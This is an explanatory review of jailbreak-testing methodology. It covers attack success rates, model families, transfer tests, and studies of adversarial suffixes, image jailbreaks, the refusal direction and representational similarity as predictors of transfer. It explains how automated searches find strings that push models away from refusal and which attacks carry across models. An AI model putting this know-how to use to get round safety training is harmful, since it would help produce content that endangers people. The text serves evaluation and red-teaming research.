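# Testing jailbreaks on more than one model family: replication, transfer and reporting

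## Targets, model families and the kinds of repeat test

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with a request that its safety training should make it refuse, such as a request for help with weapons, fraud or abuse. Researchers keep finding new jailbreaks. Some attacks are fixed templates that a person wrote. Others are search procedures, in which a program tries many variants of a prompt and keeps what works.

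Researchers who publish an attack usually test it on one model or a handful and report the share of requests that got through. Others later tend to cite that figure as a fact about the attack itself, or about language models in general. Whether the figure generalizes depends on how the attack performs on other models, including newer ones and ones from other developers. Testers can check this in several ways, which do not all measure the same thing.

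### The parts of a jailbreak test

A test starts from a list of harmful requests. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) used 50 from a public collection. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) used 264, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm. MLCommons is a consortium that publishes standard tests for AI systems. The attack then turns each request into another prompt. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak as a transformation of a harmful prompt that succeeds if the model's answer fulfils the intent of the original.

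The tester sends the altered prompt to the target model, which many papers call the "victim", and measures success on it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the target as a model together with its settings: the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's text), the temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of words) and the limit on length. The same model name can also refer to different versions of a model, because a provider may use it for different snapshots (dated, fixed versions) or for a quantized copy, which stores the model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory.

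Finally, a judge, which can be a person, a rule or a model, decides whether a response counts as a success. The judge compares the response with the original request because the disguised version may hide what the attacker wanted.

If the judge gives request *i* a verdict J*ᵢ* of 1 for success or 0 for failure, and the attacker gets one attempt at each of *n* requests, the attack success rate (ASR) is

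ASR = (1/n) × (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ)

If the judge gives a verdict of 1 on 60 of 100 requests, the attack success rate (ASR) is 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is a little misleading. The ASR counts requests on which at least one attempt succeeded, not successful attempts, so a tester who allows more attempts per request gets a higher ASR from the same attack. Judges also make mistakes, which is another reason to be wary of an ASR reported without its judge and number of attempts.

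An ASR also needs a baseline, because models answer some harmful requests even without an attack. Across eight models, Maple and colleagues found unsafe responses to 11.08% of the plain requests and 18.65% of the attacked ones. Reporting only the 18.65% would attribute to the attacks many failures that happen without them.

### What counts as a model family

When an attack works on two models, the second success is weaker evidence that the attack works broadly if the models are closely related, since they may share a weakness. Models are usually grouped by family, which means one developer's series of base models and the models fine-tuned from them. A base model is the result of the first long training run on general text. Fine-tuning is the shorter training afterwards that turns it into, for example, a chat assistant.

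*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes a stricter version, a tree whose root is a pretrained model that nobody has fine-tuned and in which every other model has exactly one parent. A model's name is a poor guide to its place in such a tree. Academic researchers made Vicuna, a frequent target in jailbreak papers, by fine-tuning Meta's Llama. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) also treats OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B, which Nvidia published, as a Llama descendant. A tester who reports success on Llama, Vicuna and the Nvidia model has therefore shown it on only one family.

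Llama 2 and Llama 3 share a developer and a name, but Meta gave Llama 3 a different tokenizer, the component that cuts text into the numbered units a model reads. The two tokenizers may therefore split an attack that relies on odd strings of characters into different units. Meta also pretrained Llama 3 from scratch, so the two models belong to separate families under the strict definition and to the same family only under the looser one, which groups models by developer.

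Some models do not fit a family tree because they have more than one parent. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) traces a family of 143 models to one checkpoint (a saved state of a model's weights), Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-7B. Some of the 143 are merges, made by averaging the weights of several models. Averaging requires networks of the same shape, so merging probably blurs the branches within a family more often than the border between families.

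A model trained on the outputs of another developer's model may also pick up some of its habits, possibly including what to refuse and how, even if the two share no weights. Vicuna's developers, for example, fine-tuned it on conversations that users had with OpenAI's ChatGPT. A family tree based on shared weights would not show this link.

Related models don't have to behave alike either. Nguyen and colleagues gave the same 50 requests to the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. With no attack, one of their judges counted 12 successes on Vicuna and none on Llama 2. With one search-based attack, it counted 32 on Vicuna and still none on Llama 2. This is probably mostly because Vicuna's makers started from a base model that lacked the safety training Meta gave its own chat version.

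Any rule for counting families is partly a convention. The cautious choice is to count Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3 as one family, because this makes it harder to present related models as independent evidence. Maple and colleagues instead counted by vendor, with at most one model per vendor in each of two size classes. This gave them eight targets from seven developers, including two from Google.

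### Four ways to repeat a test

Chouldechova and colleagues separate an attack method from the single attacks that it yields, and this clears up a good deal. In their notation a method is a process that takes in a model, some prompts and a judge, and puts out ways of altering prompts. The model that goes in is the source model, the one on which somebody developed the attack or found its prompts. It may or may not be the target as well. With A for the original model and B for another, the possible repeats look like this:

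| Test | What the tester runs | Target | What a similar ASR would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat run | The same prompts in the same set-up, again | A | The figure was no accident of random sampling |
| Reproduction | The attack, rebuilt, in the original setting | A | The published account is right and complete enough to follow |
| Transfer test | Fixed prompts found on A, unchanged | B | The prompts work beyond A |
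| Method re-run | The method, applied afresh, so that it may find new prompts | B | The method works beyond A |

These words have no settled meaning outside the table. *Artifact Review and Badging*, from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), defines "reproducibility" as an independent group getting the same result with the original authors' materials, and "replicability" as the group getting it with materials it made itself. ACM used the two terms the other way round until 2020, according to its *New Changes to Badging Terminology*. Under the current definitions, a team that writes its own code for a published attack and runs it on the original target is doing a replication, though many people would call it a reproduction. Saying that an attack "replicated" is therefore of little use without also saying which prompts ran on which model.

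A jailbreak method can work on a second model even when the prompts it found on the first mostly fail there. In an invented example, a method finds a prompt for each of 100 requests on model A, and 60 of them succeed. The tester sends the same prompts to model B, and 12 succeed. The tester then runs the method again on B to find new prompts, and 55 succeed.

With 100 requests in each test, the standard error of the difference between 60 and 55 is about seven points, so chance alone would often produce a gap of this size. The drop to 12 is far larger than chance would plausibly produce. If B also complies with about 12 of the plain requests, the old prompts may have had no effect on it.

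Someone who ran only the transfer test would conclude that B resists the attack. B's developer might then block the hundred known prompts and feel safe, while a method that succeeds against B on more than half of the requests remained in circulation. Running only the method re-run would hide the fact that an attacker has to work on B itself, which takes access and queries and gives the developer a chance to notice. The distinction matters for attacks that search for prompts, but not for a template that a person wrote without any particular model in mind, because that method gives the same prompts whatever the target.

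A low score on a new model can have several causes at once. Maple and colleagues could not always reach the ASRs in the original papers, and they suggest differing definitions of success, newer and less susceptible targets, and optimised attacks that fail to transfer. A single score does not show which of these contributed. Running the rebuilt attack on its original target first would at least show whether the rebuild works. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) compares rebuilt attacks with the papers' own figures, then runs them on a common set of ten models.

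### Exploratory and confirmatory tests

A test is confirmatory if the tester fixed the targets, the judge and the success criterion before seeing any results, and exploratory otherwise. Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025), in *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*, borrow this distinction from fields such as psychology and medicine and apply it to research on methods. They add that a confirmatory test should use different data from the data that suggested the hypothesis.

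When researchers develop a jailbreak against a model, that model's responses are part of the data they use to choose the attack. Suppose a researcher tries twenty variants of an attack on model A and keeps the best, and that every variant has a true success rate of 40%. On 100 requests each score has a standard error of about five points, so the best of the twenty will score about 49% by luck alone. Choosing by results on A also favours variants that exploit A's peculiarities, an advantage that is real on A but may disappear on other models. A test on fresh requests to A would expose the first problem but not the second, so repeating the test on A cannot confirm that the attack works on other models.

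(A method re-run on B does not break the rule, since the search on B belongs to the method. Adjusting the method's settings until B gives way, and then reporting B's score as confirmation, would break it.)

Maple and colleagues built this separation into their benchmark. They chose the attack settings using three development models and about 15 development requests, which they kept out of the scored set. Their rules barred any model that had helped create or tune an attack from serving as a target. However, the targets included a quantized version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, under a slightly different name, even though the same checkpoint had helped generate the prompts for one attack.

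The team noticed this after the runs, disclosed it and bounded its effect. The attack supplies about one eleventh of that model's results under attack, and in the worst case it always succeeded. If R is the model's unsafe-response rate as a fraction, the other ten elevenths then average (11R − 1)/10, so leaving the attack out lowers R by at most (1 − R)/10, which they say would not change the model's grade. They had also chosen the general attack settings on three models, including this one. They concede that its result may be biased upward, and the bound does not cover bias from that choice of settings.

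The rule also applied only to individual models, not to families. The other two development models came from Google's Gemma line and from DeepSeek, and later models from both developers were among the targets. Four of the eight targets had therefore been used in development themselves or had a relative that was. This overlap did no visible harm in at least two cases, since Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it.

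Most research on methods does not get this far. Lange and colleagues surveyed 115 biostatistics articles and found that 106 evaluated a method that the same article had introduced. None described its research as exploratory or confirmatory. They regard nearly all such first evaluations as exploratory, partly because the inventors have no earlier evidence from which to plan a proper test, and partly because they know and favour their own method and may have developed it on the same data used to evaluate it. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, say much the same of machine learning. The two papers share several authors, so this is closer to one group's view than to two independent findings, but papers that introduce a jailbreak seem unlikely to be an exception. New attacks have to begin with exploratory work, and neither paper uses "exploratory" as a criticism. Both treat exploratory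 and confirmatory research as ends of a continuum.

### Three claims

How much of this a tester needs depends on what the tester wants to say.

The claim "this model can be made to fail" needs the least evidence. One success that holds up under a careful reading of the response is enough, without testing a second model. Chouldechova and colleagues call this an "existence proof". An exploratory test is sufficient, and the attack can be tuned on the target model. This may be the claim that matters most to a developer deciding whether to release a model. But as Nguyen and colleagues note, it leaves open how consistently the attack succeeds across requests and models and how much effort it takes.

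To show that an attack works beyond the model it was built on, researchers need to test it on at least one model that was not used to develop it, preferably one from another family. They also need to specify whether "attack" means the prompts or the method. In the invented example, the claim holds for the method on one further model, but hardly at all for the prompts.

The claim that an attack succeeds at a given rate across models is much harder to support, because that rate is an estimate and needs a defined population. The population could be every model on the market, the popular ones, or only those whose weights anyone can download. Herrmann and colleagues raise this problem for benchmark datasets, noting that unless the population behind them is defined, it is unclear what a comparison on them generalises to. The problem seems, if anything, worse for models, since there are fewer of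 them, many are related, and developers soon replace them. In the invented example, success rates of 60% on A and 55% on B do not justify an estimate of 57.5% for models in general.

Maple and colleagues state a selection rule: they take the most-downloaded open-weight chat models that one hosting company offers, within limits on size and vendor. Their average therefore describes a defined group of models, though it still depends on which models are included. Attacks raised the unsafe-response rate by 7.57 percentage points over all eight targets, and by about 21 points over the three smaller ones. An earlier release of the benchmark found a rise of 19.8 points on a different set of models. The team warns against reading the lower figure as progress in safety, because the requests, the attacks and the judge also changed.

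## Adversarial text and images: transfer claims tested on further models

Much of the belief that a single jailbreak works on many language models goes back to the summer of 2023, when Zou, Wang and colleagues presented a program in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that automatically searches for a string of text to put after a harmful request. They ran the search on small open models, then tested whether the strings transferred by sending them, unchanged, to well-known chatbots. Most readers were surprised that this worked at all.

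### The 2023 claim

The source models were two sizes of Vicuna and, for one of the strings, also two sizes of Guanaco, another academic fine-tune of Llama. All four belong to one family. The closed targets, which outsiders can reach only through the developer's own service, came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The team used 25 requests in the search and 388 others in the test. These are the success rates on the 388, in per cent:

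| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of two strings found on Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| One string found on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of four strings | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The highest figures are all in the bottom row, which gives the attacker up to four attempts at each request: the three strings, and a long one that joins them together. For PaLM 2, Google's model at the time, the team also sampled eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. That makes up to 32 chances per request. With one short string, no closed model gave way on as many as half of the requests. (The running text of the paper has 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, a little above the table.)

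The abstract states that the attack worked on the public versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. This is true in that the attack succeeded at least once on each, but it doesn't show how often, and the success rates on Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 are too different for one number to describe both. The rate on Claude 2 was 2.1%, or about eight requests out of 388, and the Claude 2 success displayed in the paper also needed a manual step before the request.

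The jump from 2.6% to 37.6% on Claude 1 (in fact Claude Instant 1, a smaller and faster model) is also odd. Adding Guanaco to the source models may have helped, but the third row comes from a single string, and another run of the same search might have produced a much better or worse one.

Zou and colleagues suggest that attack success rates are uneven because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations, which makes it in some sense a distilled copy of GPT-3.5. Research on image classifiers had already shown that attacks transfer better between a model and its distilled copy than between independent models. Zou and colleagues write that the proper test would be to make similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 and see whether the rates on those models rise. In one of their plots, which comes close to this test, strings found on Llama models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs had the highest average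 success across a group of closed models, but the average does not show whether the strings succeeded more often on Claude in particular. They add that Claude's chat interface seemed to filter some requests before they reached the model, which would lower the rate for a reason unrelated to the model.

The adversarial strings succeeded nearly every time on several open models that were not used in the search. On Pythia, one of these models, a simple hand-written instruction did just as well, so the strings' success there is poor evidence that the search helped. Longer searches did not always improve transfer. In one run, success on the closed models rose during the first half and then fell, while the fit to the source models was still improving slightly, so part of what such a search finds is evidently specific to the source models.

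### The same search, thirteen open models

The team told the companies about the attack before publication and expected its examples to stop working. This makes the closed-model tests hard to repeat, since a later failure could mean the result was fragile or only that the developer had blocked the strings. Partly for this reason, Meade, Patel and Reddy concentrated on 13 open models in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), the journal version of a paper first called *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024).

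The 13 models fall into four families by lineage. Seven descend from Llama (Llama 2, Vicuna and Guanaco in two sizes each, and Koala). Three descend from a model by the company Mistral (OpenChat and two versions of Starling), two are Google's Gemma models, and one is MPT, from MosaicML.

Meade and colleagues took three sets of source models from the 2023 paper and searched for three strings on each, for up to 24 hours per string. They tested on the same 25 requests that they had used in the search, which if anything favours the attack. Their judge was Llama-Guard, a classifier that Meta built to detect harmful text, where the 2023 team had looked for phrases typical of a refusal. On a sample of 256 responses it agreed fairly well with human labels (Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.72). They also built the baseline into the measure:

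ΔASR = ASR with the string − ASR without it, or zero if that is negative

The results depended heavily on how developers had trained the target for safety. Six of the 13 models (two versions each of Llama 2, Gemma and Starling) had gone through preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. The average ΔASR on all six was close to zero, whichever set of source models the strings came from. The other seven had only learned to imitate example answers, which the paper calls alignment by fine-tuning. Strings found on Vicuna transferred to some of these, including Koala, MPT and the smaller Guanaco, though OpenChat resisted them. Two other search-based attacks produced broadly similar results.

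Meade and colleagues find it remarkable that strings failed to transfer even between the two sizes of Llama 2. But the strings found on the 13-billion-parameter version hardly worked on that model itself. Their average ΔASR there was 4.0 points, equivalent to one request out of 25, and two of the three strings achieved nothing. Testing them on the other size therefore can't show much about transfer. The results do show that the method mostly fails when re-run on the 13-billion-parameter model.

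It is less clear that preference optimisation itself protects these models. Testers had also attacked several of the six extensively so that developers could make them safer, and the developers differ in data and resources. In the paper's one like-for-like comparison, the team trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data in both ways, and attacks succeeded about equally fast and equally often on the two versions. Meade and colleagues suspect that the model was too small or the data too thin for preference optimisation to work properly. They may well be right, but the controlled evidence doesn't yet show that preference optimisation makes models harder to attack.

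Another of their experiments bears on the idea that Vicuna inherited ChatGPT's weaknesses. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 on answers from its chat version. The copy refused plain harmful requests almost as reliably as models with preference training, yet after 100 steps of search directly on it, the adversarial string already raised the success rate by 40 points or more. The same number of steps on the chat model produced no gain, so the copy had acquired the chat model's refusals without its robustness. The experiment did not test whether weaknesses pass on through a model's outputs.

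The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. "Universal" in the 2023 title means that one string works on many requests. Meade and colleagues confirm this for the fine-tuned models, where strings that worked on the 25 requests also worked on requests from quite different areas. Their first title, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, used the word to mean working across models. The abstract of that version called the strings "not universal", and the journal version has the milder "not consistently transferable".

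Meade and colleagues also repeated part of the 2023 experiment in its original form, with the shorter search, 388 new requests and the refusal-phrase judge. The rates on both sizes of Vicuna, the smaller Guanaco and MPT were similar to the published ones. On Llama 2, for which the 2023 paper had given no transfer result, the strings had no effect. Meade and colleagues attribute their different verdict to testing a wider range of models, which probably explains most of the difference. But the strings in this repeat came from Vicuna and Guanaco, so three of the four models with matching results were source models and only MPT was a test of transfer. Among closed models, they again saw transfer to GPT-3.5 and little to GPT-4.

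The re-test also ran longer searches, averaging about 1,730 steps against 500 in the original. This might explain some of the failures, since the 2023 team had seen transfer decline in long runs. The repeat with 500 steps makes that explanation unlikely for Llama 2, but it did not include Gemma or Starling.

Meade and colleagues claim only that this search does not reliably find strings that transfer to preference-optimised models, not that such strings cannot exist. The later paper *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* supports this caution, reporting that strings found on a single model did transfer, including to closed models.

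### Transfer that is stronger one way than the other

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of four models to find out why some strings transfer and others do not. The models were Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 1B, Vicuna 13B and Qwen 2.5 3B. Three descend from Llama, so the four represent two families. For each of 100 harmful requests, they ran the search from 100 random starts, producing 10,000 strings per model. A large Llama 3 model judged the answers, and people agreed with its judgments 98.65% of the time in a validation sample.

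Most of this data set concerns transfer between requests on the same model, and even there success could be rare. One part of the study used 20 requests that Llama 3.2 refused when asked plainly. Strings found on Llama 3.2 succeeded in 552 of 40,000 combinations of string and request, or 1.4%.

Ball and colleagues report transfer results for only one pair of models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen, which belong to different families. Strings found on Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen more often than strings found on Qwen worked on Llama 3.2, which they describe as better transfer from a more aligned model to a less aligned one. This may be because a string has to be stronger to beat a well-defended source model, which then makes it more effective on other models. Another possibility is that Qwen is simply the easier target. Of the four models, Qwen was also the most susceptible to strings found on the model itself,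 and Llama 3.2 was the least. Reversing the direction changes both the source and the target, so one pair cannot separate these explanations. Testing strings from several source models on the same target could separate them.

Whatever the cause, the asymmetry means that a transfer result holds for a given source model and target model, in that order. Testing only strings from Qwen on Llama 3.2 would have shown almost no transfer between the two families, even though there was a fair amount in the other direction.

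To explain the successes, Ball and colleagues use what researchers call the refusal direction. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, called activations. One can average these lists over many harmful prompts, average them again over many harmless ones, and subtract:

refusal direction = average activations on harmful prompts − average activations on harmless prompts

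The result is a vector in activation space. Earlier work had found that adding this vector to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and that subtracting it makes the model refuse fewer harmful ones. How far a prompt's activations lie along the vector therefore roughly measures how strongly the model is inclined to refuse.

Ball and colleagues measured how far each request lay along the arrow before a string was added, how far the string pushed the activations backward along it, and how far it moved them sideways. They then fitted a statistical model to see which of these measures predicted success on other requests. The backward push was the strongest predictor on three of the four models. With the other measures at their averages, an increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen and about 3 on Llama 3.2. On Vicuna,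 the strongest predictor was the request's starting position, and strings worked less often on requests that lay further along the arrow. Sideways movement had smaller effects, which differed in sign between models. Similarity in meaning between the request used in the search and the new request explained less than 5% of the variation on any model.

The backward push and the starting position again predicted success for strings transferred from Llama 3.2 to Qwen. No measure predicted success from Qwen to Llama 3.2, probably because there were too few successes to analyse. So the evidence that these measures predict transfer between models, rather than between requests, comes from one pair of models, in one direction.

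The string's push away from refusal is also hard to use for prediction, because a tester can measure it only on the target model with the string in place, and by then could simply read the answer. On a closed model, only the developer can measure it. To test for cause and effect, the team reworded requests to vary how far they lay along the refusal direction. Success rates changed as expected, but weakly, with correlations of −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2.

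### Images that worked only on close relatives

A vision-language model accepts pictures as well as text. It typically has a vision network that encodes the picture, a language model that writes the answer, and a small connector between the two. In 2024 there was good reason to expect adversarial images to transfer between these models, since such images had long transferred between image classifiers and the 2023 strings had transferred between chatbots.

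*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested image jailbreak transfer on more than 40 open models, 18 of them built for the study. The researchers searched automatically for images that make a model comply with harmful requests. An image always worked on the model used to find it, including on requests not used in the search, but had little or no effect on other models. Sharing a vision network or language model with the source model made no visible difference, nor did safety training. The researchers then repeated the search on three different groups of eight models, using all eight in a group at once. Each resulting image worked on every model in its group and on none outside it.

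Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for conditions that would make transfer easier. They took four models that shared a vision network, a Vicuna language model and the connector's starting values, and differed only in how much additional training data each had seen. An attack image found on one model partly worked on the other three. A Claude model rated how harmful and useful the answers were. On those three models, the rating rose from about 15% without the attack to between 40% and 60% with it. On the source model, it reached about 87.5%.

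A tester with access to only these four models would find that the image raises the rating on every one, with an average between 52% and 67%. The tester would report success on all four, three of which had no part in the search, and a reader would take this for broad transfer. But the same kind of image had almost no effect outside this small group. The tests on those three models were real transfer tests, but they showed little more than that the four models are nearly identical.

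Searching on more related models strengthens the illusion of broad transfer. When the team searched on eight closely related models and tested on a ninth, most targets came close to the maximum rating. The design looks exemplary because it has eight source models and a separate target, but all nine models are closely related.

A tester could also have made the opposite mistake. One related model had the same starting values but was trained in two stages instead of one, and no image transferred to it, even from eight relatives. Further training of a single model also weakened the effect. An image found on a model after one pass through its training data produced a rating of only about 40% once the model had completed three passes, compared with about 30% with no attack.

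Model family is too coarse a category to predict whether adversarial images transfer. Many of the 40 models contained a language model from the Llama family, yet images did not transfer between them. Images transferred partially only between near-copies. Schaeffer and colleagues call these models "highly similar" and admit they have no mathematical definition of the term. Testing on a model from another family avoids near-copies, but a model from the same family may be one. Like Meade and colleagues, Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that transferable attacks are impossible, and they note that a different search might have found some.

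### Attacks on the input and attacks on the representation

Schaeffer and colleagues initially suspected that images give a search too many options. They estimated that there are roughly 10^100 possible text strings of the usual length and 10^2,000,000 possible images. With so many images to choose from, a search can easily find one that works on eight models but not on a ninth.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, October 2025) offers a different explanation. It distinguishes attacks on the input data, such as the text a language model reads, from attacks on a model's internal representation of that input. Models trained on similar data learn to give similar outputs for the same input, so an altered input should affect them similarly. But their internal representations can be entirely different, so a change to the representation that harms one model may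 be meaningless in another.

They prove this for a simple case. A network turns an input *x* into a representation φ(*x*), a list of *H* numbers, and computes its output as *w* · φ(*x*), a weighted sum of those numbers. A second network has a rotated representation and weights rotated to match, so it gives the same output for every input. If an attacker changes *x*, both outputs change by the same amount, and the attack transfers perfectly. If the attacker instead adds the same δ to both representations, the first output changes by *w* · δ and the second by *w* · (Qδ), where Q is the rotation between the two representations.

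For a random rotation and the most harmful δ of a given size, the effect on the second network is as likely to go the wrong way as the right way. For large *H*, its average size as a fraction of the effect on the first is about

√(2 / (π*H*))

With *H* = 4,096, a common width for a language model of seven billion parameters, this comes to a little over 1%.

Two networks that give identical outputs for every input must share every weakness to altered inputs. Real models agree only partly in their outputs, and the proof does not show how closely they resemble this case, so most of the evidence for transfer comes from the experiments.

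Gupta and colleagues began with ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Changes to the picture worked almost as well on the other classifiers as on the one they were made for. Changes to the internal layers mostly did not transfer, although changes to the first layer sometimes did. This is some evidence against the idea that the search's freedom alone explains why attacks fail to transfer, since a search over pictures also has plenty of freedom.

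With language models, they attacked the representation by feeding in lists of numbers that correspond to no words. These attacks worked inconsistently on the source model and rarely on other models of the same width. The exceptions were models whose representations were already close together, and such closeness may help to predict transfer more generally. But a search over lists of numbers also has far more freedom than a search over words, so this experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

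The comparison with text used published results for the 2023 strings rather than a new attack. It cited an average gain of around 24% on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2. In the 2023 table, the average gain over plain requests for these four models is about 23 points. The gain was only 2.6 points on Claude 1 and zero on Claude 2, which the average leaves out. Including Claude 2 lowers the average to about 19 points.

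The last experiment returned to vision-language models, using text attacks without images on 16 models from the collection that Schaeffer and colleagues had mainly used. The team searched for attack strings on two models at a time and tested them on the other 14. Some strings worked on every request to a new model, which no image had done except between closely related models. Transfer seemed stronger to models that shared a language model with those used in the search, while sharing a vision network made little difference.

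This supports the explanation only if a picture counts as input data for an image classifier but as a change to the representation for a vision-language model. Gupta and colleagues argue that text is the real data of a vision-language model, because the connector feeds the encoded picture directly into the language model's activations. They concede that this argument best fits models with such a connector. A model trained on text and pictures together from the start might behave differently. The two papers on images also share authors, so an independent group still needs to test the explanation.

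The distinction is also not enough to predict which text attacks will transfer. The strings that failed on Llama 2 and Gemma also attacked the input, and in the experiment with 16 models, the success rate of a single string ranged from 0 to 100% depending on the target.

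## Twenty open models in three families: what predicts transfer

Schaeffer and colleagues found that adversarial images transferred only between "highly similar" models, but they had no way to measure similarity. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) proposed a measure for language models and compared it with the results of a large jailbreak test. A reliable measure would let testers know in advance whether a second model is different enough from the first to be a real test of transfer.

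The team used 20 open chat models from 2024 in three families: seven of Meta's Llama 3 models, seven of Google's Gemma models and six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The smallest has 0.5 billion parameters and the largest have 70 billion.

### The same prompts on every model

The prompts came from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark that applies 33 kinds of attack to 313 harmful requests, for a total of 10,329 prompts. The attacks include role play, persuasion, ciphers and strings from earlier searches. Each model answered every prompt ten times, producing about two million responses in all. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model given fixed instructions. It scored each response from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully harmful and helpful).

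Angell and colleagues summarise the ten scores for a prompt in two ways:

strength = the average of the ten scores

success = the highest of the ten scores

If a model refuses nine times and complies fully once, the prompt has a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1. Angell and colleagues show in an appendix that scores ranged from 0 to 1 for nearly one prompt in five. A tester who samples one response per prompt would often record a failure where another attempt would have succeeded.

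The team then paired the models as source and target and measured whether prompts that worked on the source also worked on the target. This was not strictly a transfer test, because nobody had searched for new prompts on the source. Prompts that a search has fitted to one model's quirks may carry over less well.

For each pair, the team measured how well a prompt's strength on the source predicted its success on the target, counting a best score of at least 0.5 as success. They used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a random prompt that failed. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

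The AUROC measures whether two models rank the prompts alike, not how many prompts work on both. Suppose 2,000 prompts succeed on the source and only 100 of them succeed on the target, and those 100 are the strongest on the source. The AUROC is then 1, even though 95% of the prompts failed on the target. So "strong transfer" in this study doesn't mean that an attack succeeds as often on another model.

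Twenty models form 380 ordered pairs. The team averaged the two directions of transfer for each pair of models, which leaves 190 pairs and hides any asymmetry like the one Ball and colleagues saw between Llama 3.2 and Qwen.

### Counting shared neighbours

The similarity measure uses 10,000 harmless prompts and none of the jailbreaks. It is based on the models' activations. These lists of numbers differ in length from model to model and their entries have no common meaning, so comparing them directly makes little sense. But one can find out which prompts lie close together inside each model, and then compare the two sets of neighbours. The method comes from earlier research on whether different models converge on similar representations:

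1. Feed each harmless prompt to the first model and record the list of numbers at the end of the prompt, about 80% of the way through the layers.
2. For each prompt, find the 100 other prompts with the closest lists, and draw a link to each of them.
3. Do the same in the second model.
4. Divide the number of links that appear in both models by the number that appear in at least one.

Here is an invented example with four prompts and one neighbour each instead of 100:

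| Prompt | Nearest prompt in model A | Nearest prompt in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Soup recipe | Birthday cake recipe | Birthday cake recipe |
| Birthday cake recipe | Soup recipe | Birthday song |
| Birthday song | Poem about the sea | Birthday cake recipe |
| Poem about the sea | Birthday song | Birthday song |

Model A groups the prompts by kind of text, while model B puts the two birthday prompts together. Two links appear in both models, from soup to cake and from poem to song. Links have a direction, so cake to song and song to cake count separately. There are six different links in all, so the similarity is 2/6, or about 0.33.

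At full size, each model has a million links. Two models with unrelated representations would share about one neighbour in 100 by chance, which gives a similarity of about 0.005. A similarity of 0.5 means that two models share two-thirds of their neighbours. Angell and colleagues rarely saw higher values.

The measure compares only neighbours, so rotating or rescaling all of a model's lists doesn't affect the similarity. The two rotated networks in the proof by Gupta and colleagues would therefore have a similarity of 1. Text attacks transfer perfectly between them, which fits that score, but changes made directly to the representation hardly transfer at all. If Gupta and colleagues are right about adversarial images, the measure may be a poor guide to whether those transfer.

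The team chose the 80% depth because it predicted transfer best, so they partly fitted the measure to the same results they used to test it. The finding is therefore exploratory.

### Similar pairs and dissimilar pairs

Pairs of models with higher similarity tended to have a higher AUROC, though Angell (2026) called the correlation loose in a talk about the work. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. High similarity was therefore a good sign that two models would rank the prompts alike, but low similarity was little help in predicting whether they would. Some prompts probably work on almost any model and others on almost none, which would make even unrelated models agree to some extent.

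The correlation was tighter among pairs in which both models had at least 14 billion parameters, and Angell and colleagues read this as a sign that the relationship strengthens with scale. Only six of the 20 models are that large, so the evidence comes from 15 pairs. Three of the six are 70-billion-parameter Llama models. One unusually resistant model would affect five of the 15 pairs.

The 2025 paper doesn't report the average transfer within families or across them, which would help show how much a second family adds. Of the 190 pairs, 57 are within a family and 133 are across two. In the talk, Angell showed the plot with the two groups in different colours and pointed out that cross-family pairs are less similar, as one would expect if models in the same family share training data or learn from each other's outputs. But the talk gave no averages or correlations for either group, so it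 is unclear whether similarity predicts transfer among the 133 cross-family pairs, where a tester would most need the prediction, or mainly separates same-family pairs from cross-family pairs.

Whether a jailbreak seems to transfer can depend on which second family a tester picks. Angell said that one role-play attack works very well on three to six of the 20 models, including Qwen 2.5 7B and probably the Gemma 2 models, and much less well on the others. A tester who tried it on Qwen and then on Gemma 2 would report that it crosses families, but one who tried Llama 3.1 8B second would report that it doesn't, because that model resists it.

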